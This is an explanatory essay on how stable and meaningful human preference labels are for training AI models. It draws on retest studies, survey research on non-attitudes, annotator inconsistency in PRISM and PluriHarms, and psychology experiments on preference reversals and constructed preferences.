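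A changed answer isn't necessarily far from the original one. In a study by Shvets, a reader of Sumerian myths gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". On a second reading of two of the three myths, the reader started the same function one piece of text earlier or later about 2.5 and 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. Unfamiliarity with the labels can't explain this, because the reader had devised them. With a single reader, this is only an illustration, but something similar could happen with preferences. If an annotator's view of two responses shifts slightly across the midpoint, a binary label records a complete reversal.

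### Choosing who gets a kidney

The kidney studies are the most thorough retests of choices that have no agreed right answer. In both studies (30 and 82 people), Boerstler and colleagues repeated some uncontroversial comparisons and some controversial ones. Participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the uncontroversial comparisons and, in the larger study, about 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones.

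The same people answered both kinds of question in the same sessions, so if they sometimes clicked at random without reading, they would have done so on the easy comparisons too. A random click picks the less usual patient half the time, so a 1% rate of unusual answers on the easy comparisons means that at most about 2% of those answers were random clicks. Unless people read the controversial comparisons much less carefully, random clicking can't explain the 12% to 14% rate there, and most of the instability must have come from the difficulty of the choice.

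Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied the same kind of decision with a larger group. Among the 404 people who had taken part in at least three sessions, answers to repeated comparisons were unstable 6% to 20% of the time. The study also distinguished response stability, which is giving the same answer to the same comparison, from model stability, which is continuing to weigh the patients' characteristics in the same way. Researchers measure model stability by fitting a simple decision model to a person's choices in each session and checking whether the weights have changed.

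A person can be stable in one sense and not in the other. Suppose someone cares about how many years of life a patient would gain and how many children depend on the patient. In the model, each extra year adds 0.2 to a patient's score and each child adds 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a probability. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B, but B has two more children:

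$$P(A) = \sigma(0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 2) = \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$$

This person picks A 60% of the time, so two of their answers to this question will match only 52% of the time, even if the weights in the model of their preferences never change.

If the weight on a year of life falls by half, to 0.1, the probability of picking A drops to 35%, so the person now usually favours B. But an answer from before the change matches one from after it 47% of the time, only slightly less than the 52% expected without any change. A researcher who looked only at repeated answers to this comparison would need hundreds of them to notice the change. The shift is easier to see across many different comparisons, which is why researchers fit a model.

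If a session contains few comparisons, estimation error will make the fitted weights differ from one session to the next even when the person's preferences haven't changed. Keswani and colleagues still found significant shifts in the fitted models of several participants.

They also found that AI models were less accurate at predicting the choices of people who changed their answers more often. Some of this is unavoidable, since a person's variability limits how accurate any model can be. But predictions also got worse over time. Random variation alone would make a person equally hard to predict in every session, so this decline suggests that some participants' preferences changed.

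The results describe only the 404 people who remained of the 1,410 who started the study, or 29%. People who lose interest in repeated surveys may also answer them more carelessly, in which case the full group's answers would have been less stable than those of the 404. Professional annotators are also a selected group, but they are selected differently, since a data vendor can stop giving work to people who perform badly.

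People may change their answers more often when comparing AI responses than when comparing kidney patients. A kidney comparison lists only a few characteristics, so a participant can apply a rule, such as always choosing the patient who would gain more years. Two AI responses may differ in dozens of ways, and a reader may notice an error in one of them the first time but miss it the next. But in many pairs one response is plainly better, and the kidney participants almost never changed their answers in clear cases.

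### Putting the figures on one scale

Boerstler and colleagues counted departures from each person's usual answer, whereas the 68% for AI responses compares two occasions. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *q*, the previous section's formula for agreement between independent choices gives the rate of disagreement:

$$P(\text{different answers}) = 2q(1-q)$$

With *q* at 14%, this gives 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%.

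The 24% assumes that every person is equally unsteady on every comparison. If people instead effectively flipped a coin on 28% of comparisons and always gave the same answer on the rest, they would still depart from their usual answer 14% of the time on average, but two answers would differ on only 14% of comparisons (half of the 28%). With an average departure rate of 14%, two answers therefore differ on between 14% and 24% of comparisons.

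The table gives the main results as rates of disagreement between two occasions. The rows for the kidney studies range from the coin-flip case to the equal case. The row for Keswani and colleagues assumes that their 6% to 20% is how often people departed from their usual answer. If it were already a rate of disagreement between two occasions, it would need no conversion.

| Study | People | What they judged | Different answers on two occasions |
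|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 | Which AI response they preferred | 32%, including moves to a tie |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | not given here | Four language processing tasks | about 25% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | 82 | Controversial kidney choices | 12% to 24% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | 30 and 82 | Uncontroversial kidney choices | 1% to 2% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | Kidney choices | 6% to 32% |

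On this scale, people changed their choices between AI responses somewhat more often than they changed controversial kidney choices, but the gap may not be real. The confidence interval for the AI figure extends down to about 23%, even before accounting for the small sample of ten people, and some of the changes counted in the 32% were probably moves to "about the same". A cautious reading is that when AI responses differ noticeably, but not in obvious quality, choices between them are about as stable as difficult moral choices and much less stable than easy ones.

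The studies also differ in their delays and in how many times participants answered. The kidney participants answered up to ten times within two weeks, which gave them more chances to remember a comparison or settle on a rule for it than the participants in the memory study, who answered only twice. An annotator who sees a comparison once has no such chances.

### Which answers change

Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult and on those that took them longer to answer. This fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which two options with similar scores each have a good chance of being chosen each time. People plausibly also need more time to decide between such options. Similarly, in the retest on AI responses, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the retest was too small to confirm the pattern.

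If the pattern holds for AI responses, a developer could use response times and difficulty ratings to estimate which labels are unstable without asking anyone twice. Annotation software can record response time at no extra cost, and a question about difficulty takes a few seconds to answer. But a slow choice may reflect the length of the responses rather than doubt, and a very fast one may come from an annotator who didn't read them. A developer would have to compare each time with what is normal for that annotator and that amount of text.

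Some people also change their answers more often than others. In the kidney data of Keswani and colleagues, the least stable participants were the hardest to predict. A developer who knew which annotators were unstable could give their labels less weight, but this would be risky if those annotators had judged harder comparisons or had changed their minds for good reasons. How often people change their answers doesn't settle whether a later answer should replace an earlier one.

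The retests of AI responses leave several basic questions unanswered. In the memory study, people judged answers to their own questions, so the results may not carry over to annotators who judge answers to a stranger's questions under long written guidelines. The study tested only a three-day delay, so it can't show whether agreement keeps falling over weeks or levels off right away. 75 comparisons are also too few to show whether people are more consistent about facts than about tone, or about harmless requests than about political ones.

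This would not take a very large study. If the true rates of agreement match those in the memory study, 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, a researcher would need about 150 repeated comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need somewhat more if each person contributed many comparisons. At Lambert's prices of roughly $1 to $10 per human preference, 300 repeats in total would cost between $300 and $3,000.

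## Answers given without a preference

An annotator who changes an answer may have had no preference to begin with. People sometimes answer questions they have no view on, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. If many preference labels are non-attitudes, a developer who collects more of them learns nothing more about what people want.

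### Why survey answers change

The political scientist Philip Converse made the problem famous in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews that asked more than a thousand Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered at random.

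One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions on it and everyone else answered at random. If 65% of people give the same answer both times they are asked an evenly split question, his model implies that 30% have fixed opinions and 70% answer at random (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65).

He tested the model on people who switched sides between the first two interviews. If the model is right, these people were all guessing, so their second answer shouldn't predict their third. The correlation was close to zero. This is good evidence against gradual changes of mind, because people who had really changed sides would tend to stay there. But it doesn't show that anyone was guessing, because people with stable preferences could produce the same result. If everyone gives their favourite answer 80%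 of the time, and the two favourites are equally common, then someone who says A and then B is equally likely to favour either one, and their third answer is equally likely to be A or B.

Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that most people have stable opinions but that vague questions measure them badly. With three interviews, an analyst can try to separate the two. If ρ is the reliability of the question and *s* the stability of the underlying opinions between two interviews, the observed correlations are:

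$$r_{12} = \rho s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho s_{12} s_{23}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 and the stability is 1, so all the instability counts as measurement error. Achen estimated that underlying opinions were highly stable. He also found that education and interest in politics explained little of the error, so he attributed it more to the questions than to the respondents.

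But this kind of calculation counts all temporary variation as error, whatever its cause. If 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% answer by coin flip each time, all three correlations are also 0.4, and the formula again gives perfect stability.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) argued that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. People who mentioned conflicting considerations changed their answers more often. Suppose four of someone's five considerations favour response A. If one comes to mind at random each time they are asked, they pick A 80% of the time and give the same answer twice 68% of the time. If three come to mind independently and the majority decides, the two answers match 81% of the time.

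Researchers can tell these explanations apart more easily by changing the question than by repeating it. If Achen is right, clearer wording should make answers more stable, but it can't do so for people who have no opinion. If Zaller and Feldman are right, new wording should push many people's answers in the same direction, because it brings different considerations to mind. People whose considerations all point one way should hardly change their answers.

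### Four kinds of answer from annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They divide annotators' answers into four kinds, with a different treatment for each:

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Large changes on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference, formed while answering | Different answers to equivalent questions | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
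| Measurement artifact | Ratings that don't fit the content, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, possibly not yet settled | Consistent answers, or moderate changes on questions of value | Use for training |

The datasets had no deliberate repeats, so the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. They counted two prompts as similar if they scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences in both datasets.

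In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, but did not rate responses. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person rated the same standard friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

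PluriHarms reports seven pairs of similar prompts and classes three of the pairs as equivalent. One of those three was a pair of requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and someone rated one request 100 and the other 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%).

### What the inconsistency rates measure

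The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the ratings conflicted, so it does not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The 25 cases make up 3.7% of the 683 similar pairs. This count would miss some non-attitudes, because two ratings placed at random on the scale fall within 15 points of each other about 28% of the time.

The classification also depends heavily on content. The researchers classed all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the other 18. This is partly true by definition, because they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content of each case. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, the researchers' main concern, and none of those were classed as non-attitudes. Random scores for messages like "Hi there!" are undesirable,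 but they would have little effect on a model's values.

A more basic problem with the 19.9% figure is that the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the annotator gave different scores to different texts, as the rating scale is meant to allow. A robustness check makes the figure harder to interpret. With the same similarity threshold of 0.9, it yields 43,933 pairs in PRISM, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. Many of these pairs are probably different models' answers to the same prompt, since each of the 8,011 conversations in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* opens with several such answers.

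Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure fits the larger pool much better than the smaller one, so it may mostly reflect people liking one answer more than another.

Identical responses may have been rated in different settings. PRISM participants rated the opening answers side by side, so someone might give a greeting 100 when it is the best on the screen and 10 when the others are better. This would not affect a developer who uses only the order of responses on each screen. After the opening turn, participants rated two responses from the same model together. Short replies may sometimes have been identical, so some of the 44 cases could be two scores from one screen.

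Four of the nine published PRISM cases include a score of exactly 50, although the slider didn't show participants the number. Some may have aimed for the middle, but if the slider started there, others may not have moved it.

The 35.7% inconsistency rate for PluriHarms (240 of 673 comparisons) includes many sensible judgments. The researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful in four of the seven pairs, which supply 392 of the comparisons. In about 106 of those, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. These judgments make up roughly 44% of the "inconsistencies".

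The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. About 29% of comparisons on them differed by more than 15 points. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so many annotators leaned the same way, which random answers wouldn't produce. The lower-rated version mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded like ordinary engineering to people who know little about reactors. The other technical pair was about finding weaknesses in an app. Its two versions averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Random answers could explain this, as could annotators noticing different things in each version.

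Inattention is a simpler explanation for all of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. Their PluriHarms data supports this reply. The third equivalent pair asked for public information about executives at Goldman Sachs, and only 5% of annotators rated its two versions more than 30 points apart. If people had moved the slider at random, about half would have given ratings that far apart on any pair. The reply is weaker for PRISM, where carelessness explains a greeting scored 10 at least as well as the absence of an attitude does.

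### Do inconsistent annotators see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to study the effect on harm labels. They divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings. They treat a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the ratio correlated with the average harm rating at −0.65.

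This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to cover requests from harmless to clearly harmful. They had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt at different levels of harm, then chose 150 prompts from the results. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious requests on the same theme will have a higher ratio than one who rates everything on that theme as dangerous.

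The scale's upper limit could also produce part of the link. Suppose two annotators agree on the order of ten prompts. The first rates five prompts on one theme 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five milder prompts on another theme 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The second doubles every score, but the scale stops at 100, so the first theme gets 80, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio for that theme is about 0.05 for the second annotator and 0.30 for the first. Averaged over both themes, it is 0.09 for the second and 0.19 for the first. The second, stricter annotator therefore looks twice as consistent, although neither answered at random.

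Ghafouri and colleagues also use the link to argue against richer noise models, saying that standard models are badly suited to noise that leans toward permissive ratings. But a model that accounted for the limit at the end of the scale, and for real differences between prompts on the same theme, might reproduce much of this lean without any non-attitudes.

They also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to combine these two counts, which add up to 28 prompts (18.7%), but the filter itself flipped 11.3%.

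That figure also needs a baseline, because annotators split almost evenly on some prompts, and using only half of them, however chosen, could change those prompts' category. The researchers don't report how many prompts change category when the half is chosen at random. But the more consistent annotators also gave higher ratings, so filtering for them would probably move more borderline prompts into the harmful category than out of it.

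### Filtering and weighting annotators

If an answer is random, a developer who removes it loses only the money spent on the label. But removing an annotator who picks the same favourite 80% of the time discards useful evidence. Down-weighting keeps some of that evidence, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve a reward model.

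*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) weights participants by how consistently they respond when a scene is repeated. Ten participants looked at 1,800 scenes and, for each, chose which of five actions they would like a robot to take, picking as many as they wanted. Twenty scenes appeared twice without being marked as repeats. A participant's weight is the share of their action selections that stayed the same between the two showings. The researchers use the weights only to average AI models' test scores across participants, so every preference stays in the data.

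These weights are quite lenient. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average. Someone who selected each action at random at that rate would repeat about half of their decisions and get a weight of about 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent person. Using kappa instead would give the random participant a weight of about zero. Someone who selected all five actions every time would also get a weight of 1, without expressing any preference between them.

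The weighting also makes little difference to the results. The best-scoring version of one model, Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct, gets 73.85% with the weights and 73.45% with a plain average of the ten participants' scores.

Weights that matter more would need more repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator. With 20 repeated binary choices, a person whose true agreement rate is 80% has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70%, so a developer who removed everyone below 70% would lose some good annotators by chance.

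Inconsistency may depend more on the topic than on the annotator. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, differences between harm themes account for about half of the unexplained variance in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between people for only about 11%. This suggests changing the questions before removing annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving greetings and similar messages out of preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

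Weighting annotators by consistency makes most sense when they are all estimating the same fact. If their errors are independent, the ideal weight for an annotator who answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 1.39 at 80%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. A question of value may have no shared right answer, and weighting by consistency then gives more weight to people whose minds are made up. If Zaller and Feldman are right, those who lose weight include people who see good reasons on both sides.

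In PluriHarms, a filter based on the inconsistency ratio would mostly remove people who see less harm, and their ratings are unlikely to be just noise. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Part of this improvement may come from learning whether the person tends to give high or low scores, but a general tendency to see less harm is what the filter would remove.

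Li and colleagues also found that men and people who were more educated or more liberal tended to rate prompts as less harmful, though personal traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio. A developer could therefore apply the filter, check that the mix of ages, genders and politics had hardly changed, and still have removed many of the more permissive annotators. Comparing the average harm ratings of the people kept and the people removed would reveal this.

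## Preferences formed while answering

An annotator with no prior preference between two responses may form one while answering. They might notice that one response is more accurate and the other warmer, decide that accuracy matters more, and pick the first. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Unlike a non-attitude, it is based on reasons, but the way of asking can influence which reasons come to mind.

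Researchers make three claims when they say that people form preferences while answering. The first is that recorded preferences depend on the procedure, so the same person would rank the same options differently in another format. The second is that people have no complete ranking of the options before someone asks. The third is that answering creates a preference, which then lasts. Wu (2026) makes all three in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of annotators who fail to notice that their choice was swapped. Wu argues that the setting of the question shapes the labels, that people assemble preferences instead of retrieving them, and that accepting a swapped choice can change later choices.

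These claims need separate evidence. Someone could hold a complete ranking but report it badly in some formats, which would make only the first claim true. Only the second would be true of someone who had no ranking beforehand but worked out the same one every time, whatever the format.

### The argument from disagreeing procedures

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments in support of the view that people construct their preferences. Slovic draws on the psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson, who describe people as "adaptive" decision makers. They say people choose a strategy that suits the task, such as relying on the most important attribute or ignoring whatever the options have in common, rather than reading their preferences off a master list. Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or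 surgical treatments.

The main evidence comes from tests of procedure invariance, the condition that equivalent ways of asking for a preference yield the same ordering of the options. Weight satisfies a similar condition. If one stone is heavier than another on a pan balance, it also gives the higher reading on a kitchen scale. The argument from preferences that violate the condition has two premises and a conclusion:

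1. If people only reported a ranking they already held, equivalent ways of asking would give the same ordering, apart from random errors.
2. Equivalent ways of asking give systematically different orderings.
3. So people do not only report a ranking they already held.

The argument is valid, but the first premise applies only if the two procedures are equivalent. "Which response is better?" and "How helpful is each response?" may be different questions, in which case different answers to them are not inconsistent. The conclusion also does not establish the second claim about construction, because a person may hold a complete ranking and report it through a procedure that distorts it.

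### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Gambles suit this test because anyone who would rather play one bet than another should also want more money for giving it up. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between paired bets and later to price each bet on its own. One bet in each pair was fairly safe and the other was a long shot. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

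| Experiment | People | Pairs | Price asked for | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 6 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | 49 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | Selling, real bets | 56% | 11% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of each kind of choice. In the first experiment, participants also marked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. The average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and it was just as high when they later reversed their preference.

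In the third experiment, participants played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. They made each choice and set each price three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their first two and invited them to reconsider. When participants' final choice was the safer bet, it still conflicted with their final prices more than half the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little for the risk. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safer bets. The pairs in the second experiment varied enough to show that people also paid attention to different things when choosing than when pricing. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safer bet, the more often people chose the safer one (a correlation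 of 0.82 across the 49 pairs). The ratio of the amounts to win had almost no correlation with choices (−0.03) but correlated 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher.

The result also held outside the laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino customers in Las Vegas and included bets that would lose money on average. Slovic reports that for one typical pair, 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the long shot.

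The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They considered thirteen objections and possible artifacts. One was that participants behave oddly when psychologists run the study, so economists ran this one. They added special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, and let participants say they were indifferent. Slovic reports that reversals remained "much in evidence". Incentives seemed to make reversals more common, although economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the money on a desk in front of the participant, and still found substantial numbers of reversals.

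A reversal doesn't strictly prove that the procedure matters, because preferences could be circular. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by also offering participants a cash amount between their two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. If they prefer the long shot to $4.50 and $4.50 to the safer bet, their preferences are circular. If they would take $4.50 instead of the long shot, they overpriced the long shot by their own choices. According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals were circular and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals.

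This strongly supports the second premise, at least for choices and prices. It doesn't show which of the two answers is the true preference, since "overpriced" here only means inconsistent with the person's choices.

### Different questions give attributes different weights

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) offered a more general explanation in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They proposed that the weight a person gives to each attribute of an option depends on the kind of answer they have to give. The most important attribute counts for more in a choice than in a matching task, where people adjust one option until it is as good as the other.

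In one problem, 67% of respondents chose a $55 million road safety programme over one that saved fewer lives at a lower cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Anyone who filled in less than $55 million for the first programme would presumably reject it at its actual cost. Only 4% of the preferences inferred this way favoured the programme that saved more lives.

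A similar reversal could happen with AI responses. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Response A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and response B scores 7 for accuracy and 8 for warmth. An annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and warmth 0.3 when choosing, but weights them equally when rating:

| | Response A | Response B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 | A |
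| Rating | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5 | B |

The annotator's view of each response's accuracy and warmth is the same in both rows, and only the relative weight given to these qualities differs. When choosing, the annotator would give up 2.3 points of warmth for one point of accuracy, but when rating, only one point of warmth. A reward model trained on the choices would therefore push the assistant further toward accuracy than one trained on the ratings.

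The preference switches from A to B when the weight on accuracy falls below two-thirds. If A were also warmer than B, A would rank higher under any positive weights. Contingent weighting can therefore reverse preferences only when the responses involve a trade-off, which may be why judgments between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are more stable.

Equal weights probably exaggerate the effect of switching from choices to ratings. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings fell between choices at one extreme and matching and pricing at the other. Judgments of how strongly people preferred one option resembled choices. People make that kind of judgment when they use Anthropic's eight-point comparison scale, so it would probably produce much the same weights as a binary choice. With gambles, too, attractiveness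 ratings depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did.

The answer scale matters as well as the type of task. Pricing a bet in dollars may draw attention to its dollar amounts. Slovic describes an experiment in which reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week of free films or a restaurant dinner instead of money. The remaining 24% suggests that the shared dollar scale explains only part of the effect. Gambles differ greatly from chatbot replies, but Wu cites evidence that simple changes of wording or display also shift annotators' preferences.

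### Could people still have a stable ranking?

The simplest alternative is that people have one ranking and make random errors in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by assuming that a participant truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, in choosing and pricing alike, and that errors in the two tasks are independent. Let *a* be the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet and *d* the share in which both favour the long shot. Let *b* be the share of reversals in which the choice favours the safer bet, and *c* the share of the opposite reversals. Then:

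$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

In the first experiment these shares were 0.085, 0.459, 0.425 and 0.031, so *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be about 0.29. This is impossible, because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25 for any probability *p*. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because random choices could produce a similar pattern. Prices favoured the long shot 88% of the time. If those prices reflected the true ranking and participants chose at random, 88% of those who chose the safer bet would price the long shot higher, and 12% of those who chose the long shot would price the safer bet higher. The observed figures, 83% and 6%, are fairly close. But random choice fits the other results badly, since participants mostly described their preferences as fairly strong and their choices in the second experiment closely followed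 the possible losses. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the type of response and random variation in choice, which seems more plausible than either explanation alone.

Charles Plott, one of the economists who tried to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Early answers in an unfamiliar task would therefore reveal little about those preferences. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Grether and Cox varied incentives, repetition and feedback, and compared decisions inside and outside markets. Slovic reports that their work and an earlier study by Chu and Chu eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but Collins and James describe Grether and Cox's result as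 a reduction.

Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean that people discovered what they wanted. A participant who loses money whenever a price conflicts with a choice has a reason to make the two agree, whichever was right. In interviews, Lichtenstein and Slovic also urged 11 of the 14 participants in their third experiment to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed one after seeing how an experimenter could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet, buying the safer bet back at their lower price and starting again. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they really felt.

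A better test would have some people practise choosing between options and others practise pricing them. If practice reveals existing preferences, both groups should end up with the same ranking. If it only teaches people to be consistent, each group might settle on the ranking that its procedure favours.

Annotators usually get much weaker feedback than participants in these markets. They choose between pieces of advice without following them, so they rarely learn whether the response they rejected would have served them better. Even if Plott's hypothesis is correct about experienced users, it therefore gives developers little reason to trust annotators' labels.

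The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson has argued that people also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like certain things that may lie dormant until people encounter those things. For example, someone who has never used an assistant that asks clarifying questions might say they would find it annoying, then come to like it after a week. Being asked for their opinion didn't create that liking, even though they could not have reported it beforehand.

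Both accounts are compatible with recorded answers depending on the procedure, but they challenge the inference that people have no preferences until someone asks. The experiments on reversals can't rule out either account, because people can construct a first answer even if a more stable preference would emerge later. The experiments do count against the idea that people know all their preferences and can state them in any format.

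### Coherent answers from an arbitrary start

Showing that answering creates a lasting preference requires evidence about later answers. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people first encountered an arbitrary number, sometimes derived from their own social security number, and then valued familiar products or simple pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The number strongly influenced the first valuation. Later valuations varied sensibly with the quality or quantity on offer.

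In an invented example, one person starts from a high number and values an ordinary bottle of wine at $40 and a better one at $50. Another starts from a low number and values the same bottles at $16 and $20. The starting number has nothing to do with wine, but it sets the overall level of each person's answers. Both people value the better wine 25% more, so each set of answers looks as though it came from a settled preference. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order".

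They also report that experience with a product did not weaken the effect and that markets did not necessarily reduce it. This fits poorly with the discovered preference hypothesis, which predicts that experience should weaken the effect. The effect was not limited to cash prices, so the unfamiliarity of naming a price can't fully explain it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, questions whether people can always tell if a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

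MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* gives the strongest form of the third claim, that preferences are malleable until a first decision "imprints" them and leaves them largely fixed. Coherent answers within an experiment are only weak evidence for this, because people may remember their first valuation and stay consistent with it for the rest of the session, yet no longer hold it a month later. Simon et al. (2008), who examine constructed preferences over time, note that people often change their preferences while making a decision. These changes could also reverse afterwards.

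To test whether the question format has a lasting effect on preferences, a researcher could have one group choose between pairs of responses and another group rate them, then give both groups the same choices a month later. If the groups' choices differed, the effect of the first format would have lasted. Retesting a single group can't show this, because an annotator who repeats an answer may have held the preference all along or formed it by answering the first time.

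An arbitrary starting point does not necessarily make preference labels unreliable. In the wine example, both people value the better bottle more, so a developer who compared only ratings from the same person would get the same label from each. Mixing ratings from different people would be riskier. Labels would be less reliable still if a first answer fixed how much weight a person gives to accuracy relative to warmth, because this could reverse many later choices in a consistent direction.

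Ghafouri and colleagues list coherent structure, meaning that an answer correlates with related attitudes, as one sign of a genuine preference. Experiments by Ariely and colleagues suggest caution, since a person's answers may fit together sensibly only because they came from the same starting point.

### Stability and dependence on format

Whether someone repeats an answer is separate from whether the answer depends on the format, so all four combinations are possible. In the table below, four invented annotators judge a pair of responses by choosing one or by rating each. Answers in the two formats agree if the chosen response also gets the higher rating. Repeated answers are independent, as in the earlier calculations.

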